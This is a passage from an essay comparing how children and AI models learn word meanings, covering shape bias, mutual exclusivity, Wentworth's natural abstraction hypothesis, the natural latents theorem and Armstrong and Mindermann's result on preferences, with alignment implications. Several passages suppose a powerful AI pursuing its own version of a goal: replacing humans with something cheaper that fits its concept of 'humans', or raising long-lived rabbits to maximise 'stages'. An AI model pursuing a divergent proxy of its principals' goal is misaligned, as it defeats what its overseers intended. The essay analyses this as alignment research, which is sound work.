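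Soja and colleagues also mention a study of how children tell whether a new word names an individual or a kind. In it, 17-month-old girls applied "Dax" only to the doll they had heard called that, but extended "a dax" to other dolls of the same type. The presence or absence of "a" settled the question for them, as repeated groundings did for the traveller who named the echidna.

### What machines do with new words

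*Perception, ontology, and word meaning* (Soja, Carey and Spelke, 1992) discusses evidence from Barbara Landau, Susan Jones and Linda Smith that by the age of three, children usually extend a noun for an object by shape and an adjective by colour or texture. This shape bias is at least partly learned. *Exemplar Retrieval Without Overhypothesis Induction* (2026) describes an experiment in which 17-month-olds spent eight weeks learning names for categories defined by shape. Afterwards, they also used shape to extend names for new objects.

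Image classifiers once tended to rely on texture more than shape, unlike people. Robert Geirhos and colleagues (2019) made pictures that combined, for example, the outline of a cat with the skin of an elephant. People mostly called this a cat, while networks trained on a standard set of photographs tended to call it an elephant.

More recent systems put shape first. Tür, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *Would you still call this Dax?*, showed five vision-language models an object with an invented name, then an altered version, and asked for a rating from 1 to 7 of whether the name fitted both. They put the same question to people, collecting 2,400 judgments. Models and people both minded changes of shape more than changes of texture. But the models were too generous, and kept using a name for altered objects when people had stopped. (The models included GPT-4o Mini and Gemini-2.5 Flash,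 so the strongest systems of 2026 may do better.)

Ogata and colleagues, whose gavagai benchmark uses shapes, textures and patterns, also tested networks that only turn pictures into lists of numbers. They counted a new picture as a match if it was closer to the positive example than to the negative ones on average. With the network DINOv2, this rule scored 0.746 when shape defined the concept, but 0.530 for texture and 0.547 for pattern. Guessing scores 0.5. By this test, similarity in DINOv2 depends more on shape than on texture or pattern.

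Children also expect each thing to have only one name, a bias known as mutual exclusivity. A toddler who sees a toy duck and an unfamiliar gadget, and hears "Where's the dax?", will look at the gadget. Kanishk Gandhi and Brenden Lake (2020) found that standard neural networks lacked this bias. They trained networks on one-to-one pairings of symbols and then gave them a new symbol. A child would have guessed one of the unused answers, but the networks favoured answers they had already learned for other symbols.

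Thai, Stojanov and colleagues (2025), in *MEBench*, tried this on vision-language models with computer-generated rooms that contained familiar toys and invented objects. Let $p_{\text{new}}$ be the probability that a model applies the new word to the new object, and $p_{\text{old}}$ the probability that it applies it to a familiar one, counting only cases where it recognised the familiar things. Their score is

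$$\frac{p_{\text{new}} - p_{\text{old}}}{p_{\text{new}} + p_{\text{old}}}.$$

A model that chose the new object 60% of the time and a familiar one 20% of the time would score 0.5. The bias was weak in the models Tür and colleagues tested, which included Gemini 2.0, and fell sharply in slightly more complicated scenes. These models also tended not to call a chair a "blomwich", and accepted invented names more readily for invented objects. Other kinds of model seem to have the bias too. *The mutual exclusivity bias of bilingual visually grounded speech models* (2025) builds on earlier work that found it in models trained on speech and pictures.

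Models may differ from children partly because of what engineers train them to do. Pal and Banerjee (2026), in *GAVAGAI*, point out that a model trained to predict the next word of a caption has no variable for which region of the picture a word refers to. They added one, and let words be assigned to no region, because most of what caregivers say doesn't name anything in view. On video from cameras that infants wore, this raised the accuracy of matching words to pictures from 32.4% to 48.7%.

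Mutual exclusivity helps a learner guess which object a word refers to, and shape helps the learner extend the word to other objects. Both biases depend on a prior choice of units. A rabbit and its ear have different shapes, so a learner must pick out one or the other before comparing shapes. Together with the evidence that networks register which patches of a picture belong to one object, these biases suggest that machines and children often compare the same wholes. They do no more than the toddler studies did to rule out the readings on which "rabbit" means a stage or an undetached part of such a whole.

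### Reasons to expect convergence

John Wentworth expects this kind of agreement. His natural abstraction hypothesis is that the structure of the world makes certain summaries more useful than others, and that very different minds will find and use roughly the same ones. His usual example is the gas in a sealed container. Collisions soon scramble the details of how the molecules were moving, so anyone who wants to predict the gas an hour later, whether a chemist or an alien, has to work with a few quantities such as its energy and volume.

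Wentworth and Lorell give some evidence that real learners converge. Babies learn words from a handful of examples, so they must have done nearly all the work of finding possible referents beforehand. Engineers can sometimes merge parts of separately trained networks, which would be surprising if the networks had nothing in common.

Wentworth's essay *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* explains his disagreement with Eliezer Yudkowsky, who is known for arguing that advanced AI will probably kill everyone. Wentworth argues that if the hypothesis is false, a powerful machine whose goal is to keep humans around will act on its own concept of "humans", and may replace us with something that fits that concept but takes fewer resources. The machine that replaced the keeper's 300 rabbits with 50 large ones is a milder example. Wentworth puts the probability that Yudkowsky is basically right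 about this at about 10–20%.

Minyoung Huh and colleagues argued in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024) that neural networks trained on different data for different purposes are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, even when one is trained only on pictures and another only on text.

To compare a vision network $A$ with a language network $B$, they took a collection of pictures with captions, and gave the pictures to $A$ and the captions to $B$. For each item $i$, let $N_A(i)$ be the $k$ other items whose pictures $A$ places closest to it, and $N_B(i)$ the $k$ items whose captions $B$ places closest. The similarity of the networks is the average share of neighbours in common:

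$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{|N_A(i) \cap N_B(i)|}{k}.$$

If $k$ is 10 and a picture of a rabbit has two neighbours in common with its caption, that item scores 0.2. With a thousand items, unrelated networks would score about 0.01 by chance. Huh and colleagues found that more capable language models were more similar to vision models, but the score reached only about 0.16 out of 1. They left open whether the remaining gap was noise or a real difference.

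Even a score of 1 wouldn't mean that two networks had concepts of the same things. The measure compares whole pictures with whole captions, so it could reveal at most how networks group pictures. Given many photographs of the same few rabbits, one network might group a photograph of Clover sitting with one of Clover running, while another grouped it with a photograph of a different rabbit sitting. The difference in neighbours would show that only the first network grouped photographs by individual. A collection of unrelated pictures can't show this, because no rabbit appears in it twice.

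### What natural latents guarantee

Wentworth and Lorell's theorem makes the idea of convergence more precise. As before, Alice and Bob make the same predictions about two observations, $X_1$ and $X_2$, but may explain them with different latent variables. Alice's variable $\Lambda$ is a natural latent if it meets two conditions.

The condition called mediation requires the observations to be independent once $\Lambda$ is known:

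$$P(X_1, X_2 \mid \Lambda) = P(X_1 \mid \Lambda)\,P(X_2 \mid \Lambda).$$

Redundancy requires that Alice can work out $\Lambda$ from either observation alone, so that $\Lambda = f_1(X_1) = f_2(X_2)$ for some functions $f_1$ and $f_2$.

An example is a pair of photographs of a hutch, one from Monday and one from Tuesday. The hutch holds one rabbit, which is either brown or white. Its pose on each day is independent of its colour and of its pose on the other day.

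| Variable | Mediation | Redundancy |
|---|---|---|
| The rabbit's colour | yes | yes |
| Its colour and Monday's pose | yes | no |
| Monday's pose | no | no |
| A constant that records nothing | no | yes |

Only the colour meets both conditions, so by the theorem it is a function of any variable Bob uses that satisfies mediation. If Bob tracks colour and Monday's pose, he can work out Alice's variable by ignoring the pose, though she can't work out his. Alice needs redundancy because Bob could use either Monday's whole photograph or Tuesday's as his variable, so hers has to be a function of each.

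### Rabbits, stages and parts under the theorem

At first sight the example favours rabbits over stages. The rabbit's colour lasts as long as the rabbit does, but its pose on Monday is a fact about Monday's stage, and a variable that includes that pose isn't natural. The theorem therefore distinguishes lasting information from information about a single moment, which Quine's critics could not do by pointing.

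But it doesn't determine which things the information is about. The value "brown" could record that the rabbit is brown, that the stage in the hutch belongs to a brown rabbit, or that the parts there do. These are true in exactly the same cases. More generally, let $r$ be any one-to-one relabelling of a variable's values. If $\Lambda$ is a natural latent, then so is $r(\Lambda)$, because anyone who knows one knows the other, and because

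$$r(\Lambda) = r(f_1(X_1)) = r(f_2(X_2)).$$

The two conditions therefore give no reason to prefer a variable to a relabelled version of it. When Alice and Bob both have natural latents for the same observations, the theorem guarantees only that each latent is a relabelling of the other. A compensated reading of "rabbit" changes even less, since it keeps the same values and changes only what we take them to describe.

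The totals of rabbits, stages and parts often carry different information. If the keeper has several breeds, a farm with 100 rabbits could have 100 one-year stages or 800. We therefore can't conclude that the theorem fails to choose among them on the grounds that they always carry equal information.

Suppose that two photographs of such a farm show every rabbit clearly enough to identify its breed, and have nothing else in common. What they share is then the list of how many rabbits there are of each breed, $s$ short-lived, $l$ long-lived and $g$ large, and this list is a natural latent. The totals are all functions of it:

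| Total | Function of the list | Mediation | Redundancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rabbits | $s + l + g$ | no | yes |
| One-year stages | $s + 8l + 4g$ | no | yes |
| One-kilogram parts | $s + l + 8g$ | no | yes |

Anyone can work out each of the three candidate totals from either photograph, but none of them accounts for everything the photographs share, since farms with the same total can have different breeds. These two conditions therefore don't distinguish between the candidates. A machine that shares Alice's natural latent knows enough to pursue any of the three, so the keeper still has to find out which one it pursues.

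Other observations would give different results. If the photographs were too blurred to show the breeds, the number of rabbits would be a natural latent and the number of stages would not. If the observations were two clerks' separate records of the total rent on a farm that rents out rabbits by the year, the reverse would be true. The theorem applies only once Alice and Bob have agreed on what to observe and how to divide it into $X_1$ and $X_2$, an assumption Wentworth and Lorell call crucial. The theorem therefore assumes some agreement about units, and that agreement can't be a consequence of it.

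Their theorem also holds when the conditions are only approximately true, which makes it more useful but adds a risk. They measure the error in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty about a fair coin toss. In their example, someone tosses a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes whether most tosses were heads, and then repeats this with the same coin. The second batch leaves about 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the result of the first, so the result is nearly redundant.

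Now suppose that one farm in a thousand raises only the long-lived breed, and all the others raise only the older one. If the number of rabbits gives no clue to the breed, someone who knows that number has only about 0.011 bits of uncertainty about the number of stages. By this measure, the two numbers are almost the same variable. But the measure is an average over existing farms, and a machine whose goal is more stages will make its own farm one of the rare exceptions by raising the long-lived breed.

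### Shared data or a shared world?

Networks might agree with one another, and with us, because people made the data. Someone who photographs a rabbit usually puts the whole animal in the frame, and the caption names it. A network trained on millions of such pictures learns from data in which people have already chosen the whole animal as the unit. The similarity between vision and language models may depend partly on this too, since the people who wrote the captions were looking at the pictures.

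Defenders of convergence can reply that the agreement should grow as networks learn from more varied data, including medical scans and satellite images, and they may be right. But people designed the scanners and satellites and decided what to point them at, so adding their data doesn't remove the human contribution. Other kinds of data could also favour other units. For a network that learned about a rabbit hutch only from the scales under it, representing kilograms would be much more useful than representing rabbits.

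The evidence from inside networks is also stronger for simple features than for objects. Chris Olah and colleagues (2020) suggested that similar features and circuits form in different networks, which is known as the universality hypothesis. They had found detectors for edges and curves in several vision networks, though they described their evidence as anecdotal. Detecting edges is close to the best way to encode almost any picture, so it isn't surprising that many networks do it, and it gives us little reason to expect them to agree about dogs. Some units in these networks respond to odd mixtures, including one that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. A researcher who concentrates on the tidy units could overestimate the agreement.

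Even for the gas, the useful variables depend on scale. Temperature is a good summary for someone who observes vast numbers of molecules at once, but an observer who could follow single molecules would need other variables, at least over short times. The natural abstraction hypothesis can survive this, since people and the machines they build will often care about things of similar size. But it then becomes a claim about learners with similar interests and instruments, which is weaker than a claim about every possible mind.

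Yudkowsky's view is less extreme than the one Wentworth was answering. In a comment on *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, he wrote that he wouldn't be surprised to find thoughts about electrons in an AI. He expects an AI's concepts to differ more from human ones when they concern what one can do with things, and most when they depend on the thinker's own workings. For example, an AI might have no notion of "easy to understand" because nothing in it corresponds to effort.

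If he is right, machines may be less likely to share our units than our kinds. According to Soja and colleagues, infants expect an object to hold together and to move as a connected whole, and a hand can also pick up such objects. A machine that handled rabbits in bulk might recognise them but have little use for the difference between one rabbit and two. This is speculation, but an engineer could test it by training similar networks to control different kinds of equipment.

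### Why simplicity isn't enough

Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann showed in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018) that choosing the simplest explanation of an agent's behaviour is not enough to identify what it wants. Simplicity may also not be enough to ensure that machines divide the world as people do, even if networks' preference for simple solutions helps them to converge, as Huh and colleagues suggested.

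They split an explanation of behaviour into a reward $R$, which is what the agent wants, and a planner $p$, which turns wants into actions. The pair fits the agent's policy $\pi$ if

$$p(R) = \pi.$$

Imagine a keeper who always raises the large breed, which of the three new breeds gives the most parts but the fewest rabbits and the fewest stages. At least four explanations fit:

| What she wants | How she chooses |
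|---|---|
| As many parts as possible | The breed that gives the most of what she wants |
| As many rabbits as possible | The breed that gives the least of what she wants |
| As many stages as possible | The breed that gives the least of what she wants |
| Nothing | The large breed, out of habit |

We would naturally choose the explanation on which she is good at getting parts, but the others aren't much more complicated. Replacing "most" with "least" adds almost no length, and the explanation by habit may be the shortest of all. Armstrong and Mindermann proved a general version of this. Any pair of planner and reward that fits has to generate the agent's behaviour, so it can't be much simpler than the shortest description of that behaviour. Absurd pairs, such as one whose planner ignores the reward, are almost that simple. The explanation we would regard as correct is probably longer, because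 it also has to specify which of the agent's actions were mistakes, and the behaviour doesn't contain that information.

People do work out what others want. Armstrong and Mindermann think we do this by relying on assumptions about what counts as a reasonable desire or an ordinary mistake, which we share because we are alike. Like the toddlers' preference for whole objects, these assumptions come before the evidence and shape the interpretation more than the evidence does.

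The result concerns only behaviour, so an engineer who can read a machine's internals has more evidence. If one component estimates the number of rabbits in each plan and another picks the plan with the highest estimate, then "she wants rabbits and always chooses the worst plan" would describe that machine poorly. Such evidence can rule out absurd planners, but not the goal of compensated stages, which assigns each plan the same number as the goal of rabbits does.

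### Sharing concepts before sharing values

Rane and colleagues argue for aligning concepts first, and illustrate this with children and juice. If you pour the same amount of juice into a tall glass and a short one, a young child will insist that the tall one has more, even after watching you pour. An adult and a child who both want to divide the juice fairly could still quarrel, because only the adult has the concept of volume. Similarly, the keeper and a machine that counts parts could disagree even if both want as many gavagai as possible.

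They take Quine's argument to show that speaking a language well isn't enough for mutual understanding, and that we should look for a shared conceptual structure underneath. They warn that, although comparing networks' internal representations can provide clues, similar representations don't guarantee that a machine uses its concepts as a person would. They recommend ongoing interaction, in which people and machines correct misunderstandings as they arise.

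Their concrete goal, that talking with an AI should work as well as talking with another person, is more modest than this use of Quine suggests. A machine whose "rabbit" was true of rabbit stages, and whose "same" had shifted in meaning to match, would meet that goal because it would say and do everything we expect. Meeting the goal therefore can't show that the machine's words refer to what ours do. This makes it a better practical aim, since it directs attention to the differences that would spoil a division of juice or a season's breeding.

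Machines trained on human writing have an advantage here. In the discussion of Wentworth's essay, Lucius Bushnaq argues that an AI that has to predict people will probably represent their values fairly explicitly, because people's goals help to explain what they do. This holds even for values that people profess but don't live up to. He compares it to predicting students' errors in mathematics, which is easier for someone who knows the right answer. If the machine already has such concepts, its designers only have to make its goals depend on them.

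Wentworth agrees that strong AI systems will probably have such concepts, but doesn't expect ordinary training to attach a machine's goals to the intended ones. He mentions "retargeting the search" as a possible method, which would involve finding the part of a machine that searches for plans and pointing it at a concept the machine already has.

This would serve the keeper better than rewarding a robot with a number from a camera. People write about how many rabbits they own, but also about rent per rabbit per year and the price of meat by the kilogram. A model that has learned from this writing can represent rabbits, one-year stages and one-kilogram parts, and can probably tell that someone who asks for "more rabbits" wants more animals. But its planning could use any of these three concepts, so an engineer who retargets the search has to check that the variable she has found goes up by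 one, not by eight, when a rabbit that will live eight years is born.
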